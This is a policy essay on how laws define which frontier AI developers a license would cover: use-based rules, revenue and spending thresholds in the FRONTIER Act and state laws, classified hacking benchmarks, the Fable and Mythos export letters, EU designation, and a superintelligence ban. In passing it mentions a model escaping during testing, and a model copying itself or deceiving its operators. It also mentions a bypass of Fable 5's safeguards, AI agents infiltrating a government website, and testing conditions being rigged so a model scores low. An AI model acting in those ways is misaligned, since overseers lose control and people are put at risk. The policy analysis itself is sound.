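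Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton University, gave a more careful version of the argument that year. They held that safety isn't a property of a model, because the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on the setting. A persuasive email about an unpaid invoice may be ordinary business or part of a fraud, and a model given only the request can't reliably distinguish the two. They concluded that many defenses belong further downstream, for example in email filters.

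Regulating by use also has practical attractions. A bank regulator already knows how lending goes wrong and can apply the same rule to a loan officer, a spreadsheet or a neural network. The rule does not become outdated when developers find a cheaper way to train models. It also leaves alone students, researchers and people who publish open models, since they usually can't control what others do with their work. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he similarly objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, and warned that smaller, specialized models could be equally dangerous.

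The case for licensing by type of use is strong in hiring, lending and medical care. A small, old model can discriminate against job applicants as much as a new one, and no plausible compute threshold would cover it. A license for such uses would usually go to the employer, bank or hospital, which knows how it plans to use the model and can apply beforehand. But this regime would differ from licensing frontier developers, with many more applicants and probably a different agency for each industry.

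The case for regulating use is weaker for deliberate misuse. Someone planning a cyberattack won't apply for permission, and the attack is already a crime, so a use-based rule adds little except another charge after the damage. By contrast, a handful of developers decide who gets access to the most capable models and with what safeguards. Advocates of regulating use can answer that attackers need other things besides a model, and that governments can control those. For instance, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. This is a good answer for biological weapons, which require materials and laboratory work, but it is less convincing for cyberattacks, which may require little more than the model and an internet connection.

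Other dangers, such as theft of the weights or an escape during testing, arise before anyone has put the model to a use that a regulator could list. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk accordingly covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. A law that regulates only uses would not require a developer to guard a stored model, and thieves would ignore its licensing requirements.

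## Thresholds on the developer's revenue and research spending

A developer has to guard a stored model however it is later used. A licensing law could therefore cover the company itself, and identify it by its revenue or its spending on AI development.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for this approach, which is common in banking and insurance. Their scope test could be used with requirements ranging from a duty to publish safety information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo, and they don't propose a license in particular.

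### The argument for covering companies

Because the risks are poorly understood, Ball and Ramakrishnan think a frontier law should mainly help the government and the public learn about them. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether advanced models will try to deceive their developers and about how to measure such a tendency. A law that applied only after a model had shown a dangerous property would come too late to help with this. It would also discourage developers from testing for the property, since finding it would bring them under the law.

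They then reject the usual alternatives. They argue that compute thresholds can miss capable models, citing OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics and probably used far fewer than 10^26 operations. They also argue that tests based on use cover too many people. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect decisions such as hiring. On their reading, a small business might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post.

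They also argue that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves rather than from any single model. Spies might steal a training method and use it to build their own models. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety. A developer might have a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with that knowledge, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone.

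Finally, they think companies are easier to keep track of than models. They count five to ten American companies at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Legislators without technical training can follow changes in these budgets more easily than changes in how the companies train models.

The point about company behavior is the most persuasive, but it supports duties on companies more than it supports a money threshold. A law could cover every company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations and regulate how it vets its staff and protects its secrets. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this combination as a sensible intermediate step. The case for a money threshold therefore depends mostly on whether spending identifies frontier developers better than compute does, and for longer. That seems plausible, because a developer that moves from larger training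 runs to reinforcement learning or longer answers still has to pay for chips and researchers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text, which they offer only as an illustration, would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. Including planned spending gives a company early warning, since it usually knows its budget in January. But a company that budgets $900 million and decides in October to spend $1.1 billion would become subject to the law partway through a project. The text also counts only research that aims at abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company that builds coding models could dispute whether it has that aim.

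### Small developers, accounting and growth

Ball and Ramakrishnan take seriously the objection that a small company can also train a dangerous model. If dangerous capabilities spread, models well behind the frontier could help someone build a biological weapon, and a test based on company size would miss their developers. They reply that the law would still need to cover the largest developers, whose models may pose new risks. They admit they have no very good answer for smaller developers. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model might become necessary but would threaten personal liberty. They are more confident about protecting infrastructure against attack.

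This reply is good enough for a law meant to gather information about the frontier, but not for a license meant to stop dangerous models, because the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. A company's total spending falls more slowly, since it includes salaries and failed experiments, but a laboratory that copies published methods can skip many of those experiments.

Another objection is that a developer could divide its research among several companies so that none of them spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that other areas of law have dealt with this problem. Courts sometimes disregard the separation between a company and its owners, and bank regulators look at whether companies are under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect bad-faith evasion to be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. They are probably right about sham companies,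 but ordinary business arrangements are harder to deal with. A cloud provider might, in good faith, pay for a laboratory's chips in return for shares.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a high size threshold spares startups and lets a small agency concentrate on a few companies. But a size threshold can also discourage growth, because a company just below it has a reason to stay there. A licensing law would strengthen that reason, since a growing company might have to stop work while it waits for a decision, and its larger competitors would already have their licenses. Letting companies apply before they reach the threshold, as with a user threshold, would ease this problem.

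### The thresholds in the laws and bills

Legislators have mostly used financial thresholds as a second test. In California's SB 53 (the 2025 transparency act), New York's amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, a compute threshold determines who is a frontier developer, and a financial threshold determines which of them have heavier duties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | FRONTIER Act, "large" | FRONTIER Act, "very large" |
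|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Money | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Revenue over $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion |
| Period | Previous calendar year | Previous calendar year | Previous 36 months, retested monthly | Previous 36 months, retested monthly |
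| Affiliates | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Main added duties | Published safety framework; summaries of risk from internal use | Published safety framework; registration | Published safety framework; yearly audit; registration; summaries of risk from internal use | All "large" duties, plus assessment by a licensed outside organization |
| Status, early December 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Bill | Bill |

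The version of New York's act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The amended act uses California's revenue test instead. A laboratory that had spent more than that on training but had no revenue would have been a "large developer" under the 2025 version, but it falls below the amended act's revenue threshold.

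The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reported in June 2026 that a frontier safety bill had passed in Illinois. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors treat that bill, SB 315, as closely related to the California and New York laws. Utah's HB 286 would have combined the same 10^26 threshold with annual revenue of at least $500 million, but it died in the state senate in 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

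The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, counts revenue from the AI system rather than the whole company's. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a system slowed or shut down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a system would qualify if training it cost over $100 million at American cloud prices and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it the year before. A retailer's clothing sales would therefore not count, but someone would have to decide how much of an office-software subscription to attribute to the AI inside it. The bill would also not cover a new model until it had earned money for a year. The model in the Hugging Face breach, shortly before the bill was introduced, had not been released.

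### How the FRONTIER Act's tiers work

The FRONTIER Act's lowest tier has no financial threshold. Under the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives, any company that has trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents and publish a report when it deploys a new model. A "large" developer must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows the framework, and register with the government. A "very large" developer must also hire a licensed organization to assess whether its precautions are adequate and to report at least every six months.

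The bill's figures cover 36 months, so they are lower than they look. Revenue of $50 million over three years averages under $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's threshold. Spending of $1 billion over the same period averages $333 million a year, a third of the figure in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample. But a company must pass both the revenue and the spending test to enter a tier. The table applies the bill and California's law to hypothetical companies, each of which has trained a frontier model and has constant annual revenue.

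| Company | Revenue, 36 months | AI development spending, 36 months | FRONTIER Act tier | "Large" in California? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no product | $0 | $6 billion | Lowest | No |
| Startup with one small product | $60 million | $1.2 billion | Large | No |
| Established developer | $4.8 billion | $25 billion | Large | Yes |
| Retail group with one model | $80 billion | $900 million | Lowest | Yes |
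| Technology group | $600 billion | $90 billion | Very large | Yes |

The retail group shows why a drafter might want both conditions. California treats it as a large frontier developer because of its sales of food and clothing, while the federal bill puts it in the lowest tier because it spends fairly little on AI. The drawback of requiring both is that the established developer avoids the licensed assessors because its revenue is $200 million too low, even though it spends two and a half times the amount needed for the highest tier.

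A company can also drop out of a tier, because officials would repeat the test on the first day of each month and an expensive month stops counting after three years. Suppose a developer with enough revenue spent $400 million on chips in one month and $650 million over the following 35 months. Its $1.05 billion total makes it "large". A month later, the $400 million no longer counts. Unless the developer spent at least $350 million in the latest month, it leaves the tier, even though its models may be just as dangerous as before. A licensing law could avoid this by keeping a company covered for a minimum period, such as the year that the EU's Digital Services Act uses.

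The bill gives a company 90 days after it first becomes "large" to file its registration. That is reasonable for a form that officials can't refuse. If the same clause required a license, the agency might not receive the application until the company had spent its first $1 billion. A refusal would then be expensive for the company, and officials might be reluctant to refuse.

### The laboratory that sells nothing

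A laboratory with no product avoids the upper tiers however much it spends. In 2024 the founders of Safe Superintelligence, including OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, announced that the company would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, its first product. If such a company trained a model above 10^26 operations, it would be in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier.

The government would then receive very little information from the laboratory. The lowest tier requires a report on a model only at deployment, and this laboratory never deploys one. It wouldn't have to register, publish a safety framework or send officials the quarterly summary of risks from internal use. It would have to report safety incidents, but only after they had happened. Outsiders also can't test models that a laboratory keeps to itself, so the bill would require the least information from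 the laboratories that the public has the fewest other ways to learn about.

One power in the bill does apply to every tier. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. Penalties could reach $10 million a day. But unlike a license, this power lets the developer proceed until the Secretary objects, and the Secretary would first need to know about the model.

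The revenue condition in the "large" tier mainly protects well-funded laboratories with few or no customers, since the spending condition already keeps out small companies. Revenue conditions are usually justified on the grounds that a company without sales can't afford the paperwork. That is a good reason to protect a startup with ten employees, but a company that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years can pay an auditor. Dropping the revenue condition would bring the well-funded laboratories in and still leave out everyone who spends less than $1 billion. The Under Secretary of Commerce could not drop it, because the office may only raise the thresholds.

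Even the revenue condition could be uncertain for such a laboratory, because the bill doesn't define "gross revenues". Suppose the laboratory keeps an average of $500 million of its investors' money in the bank at 4 percent interest. It would earn $20 million a year, or $60 million over 36 months, which is more than the $50 million threshold. Company accounts usually list interest separately from sales, but some legal definitions of gross income include it. Whether the laboratory had to publish a safety framework might therefore depend on whether its interest counted as revenue.

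### What counts as AI development spending

The bill defines "AI-related development expenditures" as amounts "paid or incurred" that are attributable to AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. This definition applies regardless of how the company treats the amounts in its accounts or tax returns, so a developer can't reduce its total by spreading the cost of a purchase over several years. If $1.5 billion worth of chips were spread evenly over five years, only $900 million would fall within the first 36 months, but under the bill's definition the whole purchase can count at once.

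But only the part "attributable to" development counts, and the list does not include answering customers' questions. Developers use many chips for both. If a developer uses those $1.5 billion worth of chips for development 60 percent of the time, the attributable cost is $900 million, and at 70 percent it is $1.05 billion. The developer pays for the chips before it knows the split. A similar problem arises with engineers who divide their time between improving a model and keeping the service running.

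A laboratory may also spend without using cash, by paying researchers partly in shares or giving an investor a stake in exchange for computing time. Accountants put a value on both, but the bill doesn't settle whether the laboratory has "paid or incurred" that value. The Kill Switch Act avoids this difficulty for chips, though not for salaries, by pricing training compute at cloud rates. The result would be the same whether a developer rented its chips, owned them or received them as an investment.

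The definition is broader than its purpose requires in two ways. First, it counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer just below $1 billion could cross the threshold by spending more to protect its models. These sums are probably too small to change many decisions, but a drafter could easily exclude them. Second, the definition covers every kind of artificial intelligence, so once a carmaker had trained a single frontier model, its spending on driver assistance would count towards the total.

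These doubts matter most to companies near a threshold. The technology group in the table spends $90 billion and would be in the highest tier under any reading. But officials and a smaller developer could look at the same invoices and disagree about how much the developer spends on research. They would disagree about revenue much less often, because auditors already check it under settled rules. Spending is still a better indicator of whether a company is working at the frontier.

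### Affiliates and foreign developers

California and the FRONTIER Act both add a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates, so a laboratory can't avoid the threshold by selling through a sister company. California's definition of an affiliate covers direct and indirect control, but the FRONTIER Act's refers only to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the Act doesn't treat a parent that owns a laboratory outright, with no holding company in between, as an affiliate, so the laboratory could leave out the parent's revenue. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might correct it, but a licensing law shouldn't depend on a court doing so.

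Neither law defines control. A technology company might own 40 percent of a laboratory's shares, supply all its chips and appoint two of its seven directors. If that amounts to control, counting the company's revenue could raise the laboratory's total by hundreds of billions of dollars. Banking law has detailed tests of shareholding and influence for similar cases, and an AI statute could borrow one.

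The bill is also unclear about how to count revenue after a change of ownership. If a retail group buys a laboratory in June, officials on July 1 could add the group's revenue for the past three years or only its revenue since June. The bill counts what the developer "together with its affiliates" earned over the previous 36 months, which fits either reading. The same question arises when a group sells a laboratory, and depending on the answer, a company could move its AI work out of the upper tiers by spinning it off. Sales between affiliates cause a smaller problem, because adding up each company's revenue would include them but using the group's consolidated accounts would not.

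It is unclear which spending counts for foreign developers. The bill covers companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce" and counts only expenditures paid or incurred in that commerce. In American constitutional law, foreign commerce means commerce between the United States and other countries. A Chinese developer that sells access to American customers seems to qualify as a frontier developer. But if it pays Chinese engineers and rents Chinese data centers, it could argue that most of its spending took place in purely Chinese commerce. The revenue test has no such limit, so the developer might meet that test on its worldwide sales but fail the spending test.

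Prices also differ between countries. A developer that pays lower salaries, or gets subsidized electricity and chips from its government, can do the same research for less money, so a threshold in dollars will tend to miss it. Compute thresholds don't have this weakness, because they count operations, and an operation is the same in every country.

A public register may help with some of these cases. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to publish a list of the large developers that have filed, so a competitor or journalist could notice that a well-known company was missing. The list would be less useful for finding an unknown laboratory, and would include only companies that consider themselves covered or have been persuaded that they are.

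### The bill in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), it went to House committees on July 23. On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, released a summary of a revised version. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full revised text had still not appeared ten days later, so the thresholds discussed here come from the July text.

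The revision would change how the federal and state thresholds interact. The July text would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois measures. Under that text, the retail group in the table would probably lose its California duty to publish a safety framework and gain no equivalent federal duty. The revised version would preserve state laws that protect the public more strongly, so the retail group would keep its California duties and many developers would have to apply both sets of thresholds every year.

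The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the new Congress begins on January 3, and its supporters would then have to introduce it again. Vedomosti reported on November 24 that Representative Jay Obernolte, the other lead sponsor, hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before then (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). The provisions the article describes, including $100 million a year for a federal AI standards center, suggest that he may have meant the broader Great American AI Act. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier safety legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain while a Republican holds the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

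## Capability tests and designation by officials

Revenue, research budgets and training compute are only proxies for danger. A government that fears a model could help someone attack a power grid can instead assess whether the model can do that. The law might set a capability threshold, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks, or let an official examine the evidence and designate a model by name. In 2026 the US government did some of both without a licensing statute. The EU's AI Act already had a designation procedure.

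### A classified test of hacking ability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for electronic spying, makes that determination after consulting other officials. The order itself doesn't define the term or set a numerical threshold for it.

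Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model under development was covered. Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could help choose those partners, who would use the model early to protect critical infrastructure. Just Security points out that the order sets no date for a wider release, so a model could stay with the government and its partners indefinitely.

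Section 3(c) of the order states that none of this authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lawfare traces the disclaimer to a dispute over an earlier draft, which would have given the government 90 days of access. The White House called off an event for that draft hours before it was due to begin, reportedly after calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. One objection was that voluntary review could become licensing.

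As a scope test, the order probably does well on agreement, because one official applies one benchmark, but it does badly on foresight. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) that the threshold may never become public, and advises developers of models with strong hacking abilities to approach the government themselves. A large laboratory with lawyers in Washington can follow that advice, but a small company that doesn't know the criteria may not realize it should ask.

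The NSA could publish the level of ability that makes a model covered, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help, and keep the test tasks classified. Driving examiners similarly publish the pass mark but keep their questions secret. Keeping the tasks secret is reasonable because, if the NSA published them, developers could train models on the answers, and attackers might learn which methods worked.

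The benchmark also measures only one danger, so a model that gave expert help with pathogens but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold.

### The letter about Fable and Mythos

On June 12, seven weeks before the threshold was due, the Commerce Department restricted two models by name. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the instrument, an "is-informed letter", by which the department tells a single company that it needs a license for particular exports. This one required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody, which in practice took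 them off the American market too.

The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On June 26 a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had first agreed to proactively look for and address security risks, among other commitments.

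Commerce relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown considers both uses novel. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that remote access to software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

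Naming a model makes clear that it is covered. But nobody could have predicted the letter from a published rule, and a competitor with a similar model couldn't tell whether it would get a letter too. A designation by name also goes out of date quickly, because the developer's next model will have a different name. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish a control with technical parameters, from which every developer could learn what level of ability worries the government. That would make the designation much more like a rule.

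### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Instead, it first released the model to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared their names with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch by July 8, and the launch took place the next day. No letter or published order required the company to wait.

The White House said on August 3 that the voluntary framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but that the White House also withheld the framework itself, which is not. Companies that officials did not invite to a briefing on August 4 had no official account of what the framework contained.

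People at the briefings described part of it to reporters. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The sources said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. The NSA's benchmark may define both phrases precisely, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

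The framework reportedly exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, note that these models do not yet match the best closed ones. But a capability test would already leave out weak open models, so the exemption makes a difference only once an open model becomes dangerous. Review before release would matter most then, because nobody can recall published weights. Under a licensing law, the same exemption would let a developer avoid the license by publishing its model's weights.

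The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers. It does not seem to have been published since.

The administration has meanwhile relied more on promises. On September 29, six companies signed a one-page accord on internal controls and audits, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as voluntary. After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the signatories would hire outside auditors by the end of December and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency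 Sputnik, quotes the White House statement.

The accord covers only the companies that have signed it, so it is easy to tell who is covered. But it would be useless as a scope test for a license, because a laboratory that trains a dangerous model could stay outside it by not signing.

### Whether the United States already has licensing

Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argued in August that these steps add up to licensing. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, he wrote that the president now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use them. He described the treatment of Anthropic as a warning to every other developer about what might follow a refusal, and said OpenAI's limited preview two weeks later showed that it had worked.

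Conner's organization is on the left, but others had reached a similar view. On June 26 the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the program a de facto "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Kristian Stout largely approved of the order and thought it better than turning AI into a licensed industry. But in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, he warned that classified benchmarks could produce de facto gatekeeping and favor established companies.

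The administration, by contrast, presented the June controls as a temporary answer to a specific security problem, and the order expressly disclaims licensing. According to InfoQ (2026), Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release as soon as possible. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he said a license was "no longer required", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By October, President Trump was praising the companies' "self-policing", and the administration had repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

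Both accounts are partly right. The June 12 letter imposed a license requirement in the full legal sense, but it covered two models that were already available and formally restricted only foreign access. The later framework requires no license, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers can decline to take part.

OpenAI's case is harder to classify. The company promised the government early access within days of the order, apparently before the controls on Anthropic, so fear of similar treatment can't be the whole explanation. But Altman called the restricted launch "bad news" when he announced it, which suggests that the government had asked for more than he expected. Lutnick also weakened the administration's account by writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

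The secrecy matters more than the label to a developer deciding what to do next. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. An ordinary license applicant can read the law, see whether it applies and appeal a refusal, but Order 14409 states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

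Secrecy also makes abuse hard to detect. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when the company disputed the terms of a contract. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he worries that an official who can restrict a model without published criteria could also do it to punish a critic or help a rival. He proposes that Congress create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

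### Designation under the EU's AI Act

The EU's procedure is much more open. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 allows the Commission to designate models below that figure, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

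Annex XIII lists seven criteria for these decisions. Three concern how the developer made the model: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute, which officials may also infer from cost, time or energy use. The fourth is the type of input and output, so a model that works with biological sequences may deserve more attention than one that only writes text. The fifth covers test results, including how independently the model works and which tools it can use. The last two are the model's reach among businesses in the EU and its number of registered end-users.

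Under the criterion of business reach, the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users established there have access to it. This settles only one of the seven criteria. If a developer sold a cheap, rather weak office assistant to 12,000 European firms, the presumption would apply, but the Commission would still have to judge whether the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

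Like the eight factors in *Serv-Yu*, the seven criteria have no weights. Two careful officials could therefore disagree about a model with modest compute, excellent test scores and few customers. But a single body decides, and it must base its decision on criteria the developer can read.

When a provider notifies the Commission that a model has passed the compute threshold, it may submit evidence that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The duty to notify can arise during training, so the provider may have to submit this evidence before anyone has test results for the finished model. If the Commission has designated a model under Annex XIII, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons. It can also challenge the decision in the EU courts.

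| | US "covered frontier model" | EU designation under Annex XIII |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Director of the NSA | European Commission |
| Evidence | Classified benchmark of hacking ability | Seven published criteria |
| How others learn of it | No public notice required | Published list of systemic-risk models |
| Right to contest | None in the order | Reassessment after six months; EU courts |
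| Result | Voluntary early access for the government | Mandatory evaluation, security and incident reports |

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public case of the Commission designating a model below the compute threshold, or of a provider above it successfully contesting its model's classification. This proves little either way, because the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and most of the leading models probably exceed 10^25 FLOP anyway. The first successful challenge may come from the developer of an older or weaker model, because the Act compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models, which keep improving.

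### A ban on "artificial superintelligence"

Legislators can also try to describe a dangerous capability in words. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of a September 2026 bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposes to ban the development and deployment of "artificial superintelligence". The bill would also pause "advanced AI" development until a new federal agency had established rules and "model review processes". If the agency could refuse a model, developers would in effect need a license.

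A system counts as superintelligence if it meets either of two definitions. Under the first, it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or someone could easily modify it to do so. Matching humans is enough, although people often use "superintelligence" for something far beyond the best human experts. The definition doesn't specify which humans to compare against. Current chatbots translate, summarize and write code better than most adults, so on one reading the ban would cover products already on sale. If the comparison is with the best specialist in each field, the ban might cover nothing yet. This ambiguity matters because the penalty is up to 20 years in prison.

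The wording about easy modification makes prediction even harder, because a developer would have to foresee what other people might do to its model next year, including with techniques that nobody has published yet.

The second definition covers systems that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or "undermining" the American government. This is closer to the harm the sponsors fear, and it would apply equally to any training method. But nobody can safely test for this ability directly, so officials would have to infer it from smaller tests, such as whether a model can copy itself to other computers or deceive its operators. They could easily disagree about how much of this evidence is enough. "Undermining" is also vague, and might cover a model that writes effective propaganda.

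The summary does not define "advanced AI". Supporters could reply that the ban is meant for extreme cases and that the agency would clarify the rest. Congress often leaves such details to an agency. But developers would need the definition on the first day of the pause, before the agency was running.

On the day of the September accord, President Trump directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their non-statutory documents, according to Crowell & Moring. This makes government vocabulary less helpful, because an official memo on superintelligence may now concern ordinary AI software such as a spam filter.

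### Australia's "cutting edge"

Australia's government announced on November 10, 2026, that it would legislate safety and security duties for "frontier AI" companies that wish to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the proposal, which includes independent evaluation, rapid incident reporting and a new regulator. The announced duties do not include a license. The government describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability".

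As a scope test, this description has much the same weakness as the word "sophisticated" in the 2023 Senate framework. It clearly covers the newest flagship model from a leading laboratory, but leaves unclear whether the fifth-best model is at the cutting edge, or whether last year's best model still is. The word "current" keeps the description up to date but, like a threshold set relative to the largest training run, it could let a competitor's release take a company out of scope overnight.

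The government has not published a draft bill, so it would be unfair to treat the phrase "frontier AI company" as finished law. Piper Alderman list its definition first among the open questions, with compute, capability and revenue as possible tests.

The government made the announcement after OpenAI agents infiltrated an Australian government health website, and it released a review of that incident the same day. A slightly older model with the right tools might be able to do the same, so a definition limited to cutting-edge models could miss it. A test based on what a model can do to a protected website would address that concern better.

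### What a capability test measures

Capability is closer than compute to what most licensing proposals are meant to control. If a developer distills a dangerous model into a small one, or finds a training method that needs a tenth of the operations, a good hacking test will still identify the resulting model. It will also exclude a huge but harmless model. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* treats "frontier AI" and "compute thresholds" as proxy terms, which can miss a law's target.

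A benchmark score is also a proxy for risk, though a closer one than training compute. Hacking ability helps defenders as well as attackers. According to InfoQ, Mythos had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, and a company would want that list to fix its software. A model with a high score therefore needs attention, but whether it should be released depends mostly on who will have access and how well the developer can stop misuse.

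The score also depends on the testing procedure. Suppose a law covers any model that solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each task on each independent attempt. With three attempts per task, it would solve about 49 percent of them, and with four about 59 percent. The same model would therefore need a license if testers allowed four attempts, but not if they allowed three. Real tasks differ in difficulty and attempts are rarely independent, so the effect would usually be smaller. Better tools or more time per task can also raise a score.

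Chance can also determine whether a model near the threshold scores above or below it. If the test has only 50 tasks and the model's true success rate is 50 percent, its measured score will usually fall between about 36 and 64 percent. Narrowing that range to 47 to 53 percent would take roughly a thousand tasks. A law could handle this by specifying the number of tasks and attempts and treating the official score as final.

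A developer that wants to stay below the threshold also has a reason to give the model poor instructions or few tools during testing. Officials would therefore need to run the tests themselves or supervise them closely, which takes skilled staff and access to the model.

Fable also raises the question of whether to test a model with its safeguards on. A test through the public service might have put Fable below a threshold until the Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards. It seems better for a scope test to measure the model without them, because a new bypass can appear at any time. The quality of the safeguards would then be part of the standard for granting the license. A developer would know from the start that it needed a license, and the discovery of a bypass would affect only whether it could keep the license.

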